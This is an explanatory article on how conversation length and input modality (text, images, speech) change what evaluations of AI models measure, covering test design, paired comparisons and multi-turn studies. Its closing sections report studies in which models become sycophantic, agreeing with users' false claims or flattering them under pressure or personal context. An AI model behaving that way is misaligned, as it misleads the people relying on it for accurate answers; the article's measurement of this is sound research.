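# How Interaction Length and Input Modality Change the Behaviour Measured in Evaluations of AI Models

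## What interaction length and input modality mean in a test

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which someone gives the model an input and scores the output by a rule. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which produce text piece by piece, and many now also accept pictures and sound. Until a few years ago, a test item was usually one question with one answer. Evaluators now also test models in conversations of many messages and on long computer tasks in which the models use tools.

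Interaction length is how much passes between the model and its surroundings during a test. Input modality is the form in which content reaches the model, such as text, image, speech or video. Both can change what a model does with the same task. Models often do worse when a user spreads the instructions over several messages, and many lose accuracy when a question is given as an image of text. To measure such differences, a test must first specify what counts towards length and exactly what enters the model.

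### The parts of a test

Suppose an airline wants to know whether a model can handle requests to rebook a flight. The task is the starting situation (the passenger, booking and fare policy) plus the conditions for success. The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and limits. Testing with real customers is slow and expensive, so a second language model, the user simulator, plays the passenger. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including all messages, tool calls and results. At the end, a judge (a model or a person) scores what the tested model did, unless a simple program can check the result.

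A test's result can depend on whether the judge checks what the model says or what it has done. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a model ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the passenger cares whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop and acts on the results, and Anthropic also points out that any test of an agent tests the model and its harness together.

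The simulator and the judge also make mistakes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, holds both constant. Every model gets the same system prompt, GPT-5.4 simulator and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judge, so differences in score should come mostly from the model, though a fixed simulator may still suit one model's manner better than another's. The paper also scores the simulated users and reports that leaving out scenarios with a misbehaving user did not change the ranking of the models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, tested several candidate simulators on 20 situations from each of 20 tasks. In human checks, every candidate was right more than 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was chosen for the benchmark, was right every time.

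The evaluation setting is everything the tester fixes besides the model and the task. It includes interaction length and input modality, as well as limits, tools and scoring.

### Five kinds of length

Ask how long a test was and there are at least five sensible answers:

- the number of turns, where a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model;
- the number of tokens in context, that is, how much material the model takes into account when it writes its next reply (a token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, and the context window is the most tokens the model can take into account at once);
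- the number of agent steps, such as tool calls, which can run into the hundreds without a word from the user;
- the compute allowed, usually as a token budget, the most tokens the model may consume in one run before the harness stops it;
- the time a skilled person would need for the task.

The length of an interaction can be measured in user turns or in tokens of context, and an interaction can be long by one measure and short by the other. A lawyer who pastes in a 300-page contract and asks one question about it uses one user turn and perhaps 200,000 tokens. A chat of fifty short exchanges, at 200 tokens each, takes fifty user turns but only 10,000 tokens. If a fault appears only in the chat, an overfull context can hardly be the cause, because the contract filled twenty times as much context.

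Turns are also harder to count than they look. Inspect, the test software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts each call to the model as one turn, while its message limit covers every message in the conversation, including tool results. AISI's manual page *Setting Limits* has an example with a cap of 30 messages. If the conversation opens with one message of standing instructions and one from the user, and every reply calls one tool, each reply adds two messages. The agent then gets 14 replies before Inspect stops it, compared with 30 under a cap of 30 turns.

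A conversation consumes more tokens than its context holds because the model processes the whole conversation again for every reply. In the fifty-message chat, the first call to the model handles 200 tokens, the next 400, and so on up to 10,000. The total is 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens, though the context never exceeds 10,000. The context grows in proportion to the number of exchanges n, and the total in proportion to n(n + 1)/2, so a conversation twice as long uses about four times the tokens. AISI's software counts all of these tokens by default. It also offers a limit on output tokens alone, so the re-reading doesn't count towards it.

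The difference can be much larger. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, although the smallest context window among these models was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model and continued the run. This process, called context compaction, lets a run consume millions of tokens while its context stays moderate in size.

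Evaluators also measure interaction length in different units. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* covers parallel tests of hacking ability in which AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns. Turns can't be converted to tokens at a fixed rate, because a turn may be a one-line command or several pages of reasoning.

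The time a person would need describes the task rather than the run. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, bases its "time horizon" on this quantity. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR's fitted curve gives a model a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not the time for which the model can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also does not count a collection of short tasks as a long one. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

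Tasks that take people longer also need more compute, to some extent. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a hacking or software task that takes a person ten times as long needs very roughly five to ten times the tokens, with a lot of scatter. But human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both multiply the time by ten.

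### How text, images and speech enter a model

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, which are chunks from a set vocabulary. Each token has its own list of numbers (a vector), and the model computes on these vectors.

Unlike text, an image has no chunks to look up, so the six open models studied in *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) use a separate network, the visual encoder, to convert the picture into "visual tokens". These go into the language model and take up room in the context, as text does. A typed question and a photograph of it therefore reach the language model by different routes and as different numbers, even if a person would read the same sentence in both.

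Test designers can give a model speech in two ways. One is to use an audio encoder, which works like the visual encoder for pictures and turns short slices of the recording into vectors that the language model takes in directly. The other is to use a separate transcriber to convert the speech to text, so the model never receives the sound. A plain transcript leaves out tone of voice and hesitation, and it contains a wrong word wherever the transcriber misheard one. With a transcriber, the score measures the combined performance of the transcriber and the model, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed.

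Evaluators can deliberately set up the same division for images. Sun and colleagues first had models only copy out the text in a picture, then gave them the copied text as a fresh question. A model that fails on the picture but succeeds on its own copy can evidently read the picture, so something else caused the failure.

"Image input" covers several settings, too. Sun and colleagues put both the instructions and the content in the image in one version, and in another they gave the instructions as text and only the content as an image. Some of their images showed black type on a plain white canvas, and others were pages of real scientific articles or screenshots of Wikipedia. An evaluator who reports only that the input was an image doesn't specify which of these settings was used.

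### The effect of a setting

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) has a notation that keeps the various lengths apart from the result. Each task i has its own number of steps, clock time, count of input and output tokens and count of tool calls, and separately a mark s_i, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The success rate is the mean of the marks. From there it is a short step to the effect of a setting. Run the same N items under setting A and under setting B, and take the mean difference:

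effect of B relative to A = (1/N) × Σ (s_i under B − s_i under A)

A paired comparison measures the same behaviour in two settings that differ in only one respect. If that respect is the input modality, the size of the difference in the measured behaviour is the modality gap.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right as text and 62 right as images, an effect of −8 points. It might have got 12 questions right only as text and 4 right only as images, in which case the average hides the few that moved the other way. Using the same questions in both settings also makes the measurement more precise, because a hard question tends to be hard in both and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. With these invented numbers, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the difference) is about 4 points. It would be nearly 7 if the two scores came from separate sets of 100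 questions.

Those standard errors treat the 100 questions as a random draw from a larger pool. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator should know which one a claim is about.

A difference between two tests with different tasks is not an effect in this sense. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and names poor perception as one cause. That may well be right, but the tasks changed along with the input, so the ratio doesn't show how much the screen images contributed.

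The scoring must stay the same as well. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union recommend using the same criteria and judges in every comparison. They allow more variation in prompts and other conditions under which the model produces its output, because evaluators may have to adapt these to the model to find out the best it can do.

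A model's score is hard to separate from the test setting, because someone has to choose a prompt, a form of input and a stopping point, and any of these can change the result. McFadyen and colleagues call benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" for this reason. For example, according to AISI, a run that hits a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect", whether the model was hopelessly lost or one step from the answer. A score such as 62% therefore describes a model under a particular setting and means little unless that setting is reported with it.

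### Repeated opportunities to fail

One effect of length requires no change in the model at all. Suppose each reply has a probability h of containing a failure, a piece of dangerous advice for example, and suppose that replies fail independently of one another. One reply is fine with probability 1 - h, and n replies are all fine with probability (1 - h)^n. So the chance of at least one failure in n replies is

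1 - (1 - h)^n

At h = 2% this is 2% for one reply, about 18% for ten and about 64% for fifty.

Suppose an evaluator compares a one-reply test with a fifty-reply test and counts a conversation as failed if any reply in it fails. The measured effect of length is 62 points, even though the model is no worse at the fiftieth reply than at the first. The effect would be zero if the evaluator scored the share of bad replies instead.

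A model whose behaviour worsens with length can have the same total chance of failure as one whose failure rate is constant. If the probability of failure climbs evenly from 1% at the first reply to 3% at the fiftieth, the chance of at least one failure is again about 64%. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator has to look at the failure rate at each position, which is flat for the constant model and rises for the worsening one. This requires running every conversation to full length, even after a failure. If conversations stop at the first failure, the failure-prone ones drop out early and the late positions look safer than they are.

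Treating replies as independent is a strong assumption. Anthropic uses the same kind of arithmetic for repeated attempts at a task, calculating that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds in all of three trials about 42% of the time. But separate trials can each start fresh, whereas the replies in one conversation share everything that came before. Suppose half of all conversations involve nothing risky and have h = 0, while the other half have h = 4%. The average is still 2% per reply, but the chance of at least one failure in fifty replies is about 44%, down from 64% under independence. In the extreme case, where one conversation in fifty fails at every reply and the others never fail, that chance stays at 2% however long the test is.

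Real results can be uneven in this way. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would solve 99.9% of such tasks within ten attempts. But if it has no chance on the third that it always failed, it can't solve more than about two-thirds, however many attempts it gets.

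The formula also applies to the simulated user in a test. A simulator that is right 95% of the time makes at least one mistake in about 64% of conversations with twenty simulated replies. The simulator chosen for *OSWorld 2.0* made no mistakes in 400 answers, but a simulator with a true error rate of 0.75% would do the same about one time in twenty. With that error rate, about 31% of conversations with fifty simulated replies would contain a mistake. The same calculation applies to a tested model that answers 400 single-reply safety questions without a mistake.

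## Instructions spread over several turns

People often open a chat with a vague request and add the details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this by giving models benchmark questions a piece at a time instead of in the usual single message. Scores fell by 39% on average. The study first appeared in 2025, and most later work on the subject uses its method.

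In one of the conversations, the user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Over six messages, the user reveals that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin has 450. The correct answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, invented four other pastries in its first reply, including a chocolate croissant. It later calculated 40,000 for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins in separate replies, and gave 45,000 as its final answer.

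### How the test works

Laban and colleagues call the pieces of an instruction shards and make them in four steps. First, a language model cuts the instruction into segments that each hold one piece of information. The team drops any instruction with fewer than three segments. Second, the model rewrites the segments as messages a user might type. The first shard must state the overall goal, and the others must make sense in any order.

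The third step is an automatic check. The team runs the original instruction, a list of all its shards in one message, and a shuffled version of that list ten times each. The team keeps an instruction only if both lists score at least 80% of the original's average. Finally, the team reads every set and edits it by hand.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best, such as one that answers a question the tested model has just asked, and rephrases it. It may reveal at most one shard per message. It is prompted to treat the user as "inherently lazy" and to volunteer nothing. The tested model is not told that more details will follow.

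GPT-4o-mini also sorts every reply into one of seven classes: an answer attempt, a clarifying question, several questions at once, a discussion of the problem, a hedge with several conditional answers, a refusal, or an empty reply. Only answer attempts get a score. Another prompt extracts the answer, such as a number or a block of code, and the benchmark's own checker marks it. The conversation ends if the answer is correct, and otherwise the user reveals another shard, until none remain. The conversation receives the score of its best attempt.

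### What the five conditions separate

The same shards can reach the model in several ways. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four tasks (code, database queries, tool calls and maths) for the two models tested in all five conditions.

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | the original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | all shards as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
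| Sharded | at most one new shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | as in Sharded, then a last message with every shard | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | each message repeats the earlier shards and adds one | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Going from Full to Sharded changes both the wording and the delivery. Concat has the new wording but delivers it all at once, and it scores almost as well as Full. So neither the rewording nor information lost in the splitting can explain much of the drop in scores.

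Recap restates all the requirements together in the last message, which closes 44% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. If the models had only lost track of scattered details, it should have closed the whole gap. The rest presumably comes from what is still in the conversation, above all the model's own earlier replies. Recap also makes recovery easier by indicating that the earlier answers were wrong and giving the model another try. A chat product couldn't easily use this method, because it can't identify the last message in advance.

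Snowball could work in a real product. It also tests whether forgetting causes the gap, because the model never has to look further back than the latest message. It closes 31% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, so forgetting explains at most part of it.

### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Each model attempts each instruction ten times in each condition, and the ten scores give three measures. Average performance (P) is their mean. Aptitude (A) is their 90th percentile, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability (U) is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

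Suppose ten runs of one summary task score 20, 20, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 and 90. Then

P = 650/10 = 65

A = 90

U = 90 − 20 = 70

A second model that scored 65 all ten times would have the same average, but its aptitude would be 65 and its unreliability 0. The first model can do the task well but often doesn't, while the second is consistently mediocre.

The measures are coarser on the four tasks where each run is scored as either right (100) or wrong (0). On these tasks, a model that solves an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's chance of success falls from 100% to 60% on every instruction, its aptitude stays at almost exactly 100 and its unreliability jumps from 0 to over 95, even though it has become worse at all of them. A small loss of aptitude on these tasks therefore means only that the model still succeeds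 sometimes.

### The size of the drop

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight developers, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The six tasks were to write Python functions, write database queries, make tool calls, solve school maths problems, caption tables and summarise about twenty documents. The summary task didn't fit into two models' context windows, which left 88 combinations of model and task. The Sharded score was below the Full score in 87 of them. The exception was Cohere's Command-A on table captions, which scored 27.7 on Full and 27.9 on Sharded.

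Aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. In the Sharded condition, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Performance dropped about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others.

The paper also describes the drop as 25 points, from 90 to 65, which would be a fall of only 28% (25/90). The 39% comes from dividing the Sharded score by the Full score for each model and task, then averaging the ratios, which gives 0.61. In this average, a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores. For example, GPT-4.1 drops 13 points on summaries (from 26.5 to 13.3) and 24 points on code (from 96.6 to 72.6), but the summary drop is 50% and the code drop only 25%.

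A starting score of 90 is also too high for the full set of tasks, though it fits the stronger models on the pass/fail tasks. Across all models and all six tasks, the published scores average about 66 for Full and 39 for Sharded, a fall of about 26 points or 40%. So the 25-point and 39% drops are roughly consistent with each other if the starting score is 66.

An overfull context can't be the cause, because every task stayed under 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000. Splitting a task across turns doesn't always lower performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document no worse when the user sent it two sentences at a time than when the user sent it all at once. Each new pair of sentences only adds to the translation, whereas a new condition in a database query can change the entire query.

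### Two messages and zero temperature

Revealing one fact per message may seem artificial, so Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into fewer, larger ones. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two user messages and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's was 32, 45 and 56. Laban and colleagues conclude that splitting an instruction more finely matters little once there are two messages, but GPT-4o's rise from 49 to 71 suggests that it matters somewhat. The instructions were also unusually complicated, so even splitting them in two left a lot out of the first message.

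Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, still leaves much of the unreliability in place when instructions are spread over several turns. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely token. Going from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the Full condition, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in the Sharded condition, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change a token, and one changed token in an early reply can alter the rest of the conversation.

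### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues searched their records for what goes wrong and propose four causes.

One problem is that models answer too early. A model that answers after the first message has to guess the missing details, and its guesses stay in the conversation. On code and maths, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the exchange, against 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. (On the other tasks, models nearly always answered at once.) Difficulty could explain part of the gap in scores, if the instructions that lead a model to guess are also the harder ones.

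Models also rely too much on their earlier answers. They seem to patch an earlier attempt when they should start again, which makes their answers longer. Final attempts in Sharded conversations tended to be 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even correct programs were 27% longer in Sharded conversations than in the Full condition.

The third proposal is that models neglect the middle of a conversation. Of the six tasks, only the summary task provides evidence of this, because the model must cite its documents and each message adds new ones. After the eighth message, 20% of citations went to the newest batch of documents, 13% to the first, and 8% each to the second and third. An even spread would give each batch about 12%.

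The last possible cause is long replies, which leave more room for assumptions. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest (55.3 versus 42.5 on code). On the sixth, tool calls, the runs with the longest replies scored higher. The comparison was between runs of the same model on the same instruction, so difficulty can't explain the result. But replies may also be longer because a conversation is already going wrong and takes more explaining.

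A better test is to change the behaviour and see whether the gap closes. A hint in the system prompt that the user may leave things out, and that the model may ask questions, raised GPT-4o's average only from 59.1 to 60.2. Training had a much larger effect in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which first trained five small open models to hold back or ask until they had all the details. It then trained each model's final answer in a conversation to match the answer the same model would give if it had everything in one message. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths without a stronger model as a teacher, so the models must already have had the ability. But the second stage trains the final answer directly, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from early guessing.

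Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. They too place the fault outside the model's basic ability.

### The simulated user and the scoring

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and it may not behave as a person would. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid, so plain mistakes by the simulator or the classifier can't produce a drop of this size. Realism is harder to check. The simulated user rarely corrects the model and never gives up in frustration. The researchers expect real conversations to go worse, because real users are messier. Real conversations could also go better, because a person who saw four invented pastries would probably object. Laban and colleagues call the experiment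 a stress test and not a measurement of natural dialogue, which seems right.

The scoring rule favours the Sharded condition, because a model can give up to five answers in a five-shard conversation and is scored on the best, but can give only one in the Full condition. This bias makes the measured drop too small, so it cannot explain the drop.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the advantage by scoring only the last reply. It reused 414 of the original instructions with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Accuracy was 91.7% when the whole instruction came in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several, a relative drop of 40%.

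Scoring only the last reply may be too harsh. On database queries, five models of quite different strength all scored between 42% and 43% when the instructions were spread over several turns, compared with 92% to 99% when they came in a single message. Scores this close suggest a common obstacle. After training similar to that in *Found in Conversation*, Gemma 4 26B rose from 42% to 64% on these queries and from 40% to 83% on tool calls, so the user must have supplied all the information. One possible reason for the low tool-call scores is that a model that made two calls in earlier replies adds only the third in its last reply, which the checker would mark wrong. If this happens often, the scoring accounts for part of the 36-point drop.

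### Newer models

The models in the original test date from 2025 or earlier. In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

The results from autumn 2026 also show the most progress in code. In the experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues, spreading the instructions over several turns lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score on code from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 98% to 95%. Scores fell further on school maths problems, from 95% to 77% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 95% to 65% for Sonnet 5. The researchers suggest that recent work on coding agents has made models more robust in code specifically.

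The drop is smaller for factual questions. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that each require several facts across several messages and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models. In most conversations, a search system retrieved passages for the model after each user message. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far. Unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, the same pattern as in the original study.

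Rewording the instructions lowered scores more here than spreading them over several messages did. Without any search, the models lost 4.0 points between Full and Sharded, 2.5 of them by Concat. With a simple keyword search, they lost 11.7 points between Full and Concat because the search no longer found the right passages. Spreading the same shards over several messages recovered 5.2 points, since each message gave the search another chance to find them. Without the Concat condition, researchers studying such a system would have attributed the entire net loss of 6.5 points to the conversation.

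The size of the drop also varies considerably between models. With search, Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7 points on average, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model in both conditions, lost 5.4. A model's score on single messages is a poor predictor of how much its score will drop in a conversation.

Some declines over a conversation don't belong with these results. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The comparison is unpaired because the follow-ups are different tasks from the openings, and the judge doesn't receive tool results from earlier turns. The paper acknowledges that it can't isolate how much depending on earlier messages lowers the score.

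### Complete requests late in a conversation

In all of these tests the model lacks something it needs until near the end. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether earlier conversation makes answers worse when nothing is missing. It takes requests that make sense on their own and puts related requests and replies before them, up to eight user messages in all. GPT-4.1 then compares the model's answer to the last request with the same model's answer to that request alone. If the conversation made no difference, each version would win half the time.

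The answer given in conversation won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 42.0% for GPT-4.1, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%.

An older GPT-4 model had written the earlier replies, so the tested models weren't carrying their own mistakes along. That makes this a useful complement to the sharding experiments. The loss looks modest, too. Against a fixed set of reference answers, GPT-5 Chat won 88.5% of comparisons without the conversation and 83.5% with it, and GPT-5 Nano didn't change. One can't set a judge's preferences directly beside a 39% fall in scores. Still, the results fit the idea that missing details and the model's own guesses do most of the harm in sharded conversations. (All the earlier messages here were sensible and on topic, and filler or misleading ones may do more.)

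Models seem to struggle with instructions spread over several turns partly because they have had too little training on them. When Graf and colleagues trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial conversations, its win rate against itself rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. Its score on a test of following instructions in single messages fell from 81.3 to 76.7, though a different training method mostly avoided this drop.

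### Requests that change along the way

Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user may add a detail (the restaurant should be vegan), revise one (Brooklyn, not New York) or switch to a related task (now book a table). They constructed each conversation backwards from a benchmark question, so that after the last message the request always matches the original task. The original checker can then mark the final answer, which is the only one scored.

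The table shows the accuracy of GPT 5.5 in per cent. Each kind of change occurs twice, so the last row has six changes over seven user messages.

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revised details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switched tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
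| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

With 50 to 200 questions per column, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Switching tasks clearly lowers scores on maths and database queries. On web search, added details lower scores the most.

Adding details in later messages lowered GPT 5.5's maths score by only 3 points, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points on problems from the same benchmark in the experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues. The difference is probably due to how the problems were divided. Two added details make three user messages, the first of which already contains part of the problem, while Chen, Chen and colleagues revealed the facts one by one. Spreading details over several messages can therefore lower recent models' scores very little or quite a lot, depending on how the tester divides them.

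Some results look much worse than they are because Tack and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls per user message. GPT 5.1 and several other agents easily used these up, mostly on searching through the code. GPT 5.1 dropped from 72% to 0% on software repair, and Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored 0%.

To test whether models lose track of the request, the authors asked GPT 5.1 after each message on the maths problems what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time with two added details and 82% with two switches. They also tried restating the full current request in every message, which raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with switched tasks from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. About two-thirds of the loss therefore disappeared when the model no longer had to work out the current request, and the other third remained.

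Leftover material in the conversation may explain that remainder. Chen, Chen and colleagues had the simulated user propose a change and then reject it, for example by asking about buying two bags instead of four and then staying with four. The rejected proposal doesn't change the right answer, but accuracy fell by a further 8 points, and about 60% of the new errors contained the rejected value or condition. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points when the proposal and its rejection were in a single message with the rest of the task, so most of this further drop isn't due to the number of messages.

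## How earlier conversation changes later answers and refusals

A rejected proposal can still mislead a model because the model processes the whole conversation again for every reply. The conversation includes the model's own earlier replies, so a mistake or concession in one of them influences later ones.

Both the content and the amount of earlier conversation can affect a model's later answers. To choose each new token, a language model weights the tokens before it. These weights add up to one, so any weight given to added messages leaves less for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If the weights were equal, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a context of 10,000. Real weights are far from equal, but according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed this kind of dilution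 to explain their 2024 finding that a model strayed from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that they tested LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, so the finding may not carry over to current models with human users.

To find out whether length or content is responsible, a tester can keep the length fixed and change what fills the conversation.

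### Four kinds of earlier conversation

In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) gave three small open models 999 yes/no questions, with "I don't know" as a third permitted answer. The question came either alone or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 user turns. The turns before it were of four kinds:

- procedural confirmations that had nothing to do with the question;
- talk about the question's topic and related topics;
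- vague talk, which used invented names in place of real things;
- misleading talk, which was also vague and pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

Across the twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of talk, the odds of a right answer over a wrong one rose in eight as the conversations got longer, showed no clear change in three and fell in one, Qwen2.5 7B after misleading talk. This model also answered "I don't know" less often as the misleading talk went on, so it gave more wrong answers. It abstained less after related and vague talk too, but without becoming less accurate. The decline in accuracy after misleading talk was small, with a coefficient about a sixth the size of the one for Qwen2.5 7B's improvement after procedural talk.

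The improvements also need careful interpretation. The odds leave out "I don't know" answers, so a model can improve its odds by abstaining where it would have been wrong. Phi-4-mini abstained more in longer conversations of all four kinds, which may account for part of its gain. DeepSeek 7B got 14% of the questions right and 44% wrong when they were asked on their own. It was therefore right on only about a quarter of the questions it answered, much worse than guessing, so it probably had trouble with the form of the task. Procedural talk helped it most, perhaps just by getting it used to answering.

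Twenty earlier turns can make a model more or less accurate, depending on what they contain.

### Agreement with the user

The misleading talk worked through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy using real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for everyday questions, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens each. The researchers then described ten personal conflicts to five models and asked whether the user had been in the wrong. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the user wrong in all ten, and a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint at this.

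Each model answered with no history, with a student's real history, with unrelated conversations of the same length, and with a short profile of the student based on the real history. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of replies without any history. The rate was 9 percentage points higher after unrelated conversations and 12 points higher after the student's own, so most of the increase from the real history did not depend on its personal content. The short profile raised the rate by 45 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 2 points with the full history and 33 with the profile. A few lines about the user can evidently increase sycophancy more than tens of thousands of tokens of conversation, although the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of its effect.

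GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the history or the profile. Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy rose by 15 points after unrelated conversations and by 25 after real ones. These figures leave out about half of the unrelated histories and over a third of the real ones, because the model wrote nonsense with them.

None of these histories contained an argument about the question being asked. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user does argue. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who is wrong, never gives in and brings up something new in each message, for up to 25 messages. The first message asked a question with a false assumption, for example that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight (they detect metal). The tested model "collapsed" if it stated the false assumption as a general truth in its own voice, and the conversation then ended.

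GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed within five replies in 25% of conversations and within 25 replies in 65%, compared with 51% and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These cumulative figures can only rise with length, so a more informative measure is the share of remaining conversations that collapsed in each stretch of replies, which can be calculated from the published totals. The table excludes conversations in which the first reply was already wrong, and the brackets give the number that had not yet collapsed at the start of each stretch.

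| Model | Replies 2–5 | Replies 6–10 | Replies 11–15 | Replies 16–20 | Replies 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% (98) | 27% (75) | 15% (55) | 11% (47) | 17% (42) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% (97) | 34% (58) | 21% (38) | 7% (30) | 7% (28) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% (92) | 52% (50) | 38% (24) | 33% (15) | 20% (10) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% (94) | 86% (49) | 43% (7) | 25% (4) | 0% (3) |

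For three of the models, the risk of collapse stays roughly level for ten replies and then falls. The fall may only reflect early dropouts, since each conversation ends at its first collapse and those that remain may be the less vulnerable ones. A rise despite these dropouts is evidence that pressure accumulates. Gemini's risk per reply about doubled after the fifth reply, from 15% to 32%. GPT-5.6 Terra's risk also rose on a second set of 100 questions, which had stereotypes built into them. It collapsed in no conversations during the first five replies and in ten during the next five, so a five-reply test would have given it a perfect score.

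The content of the user's messages also made a large difference between conversations of the same length. By the fifth reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 20% of conversations with a fixed script and in 50% of those with the simulated user, who responded to the model's previous reply. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position 44% of the time, compared with 20% to 26% for other kinds of message.

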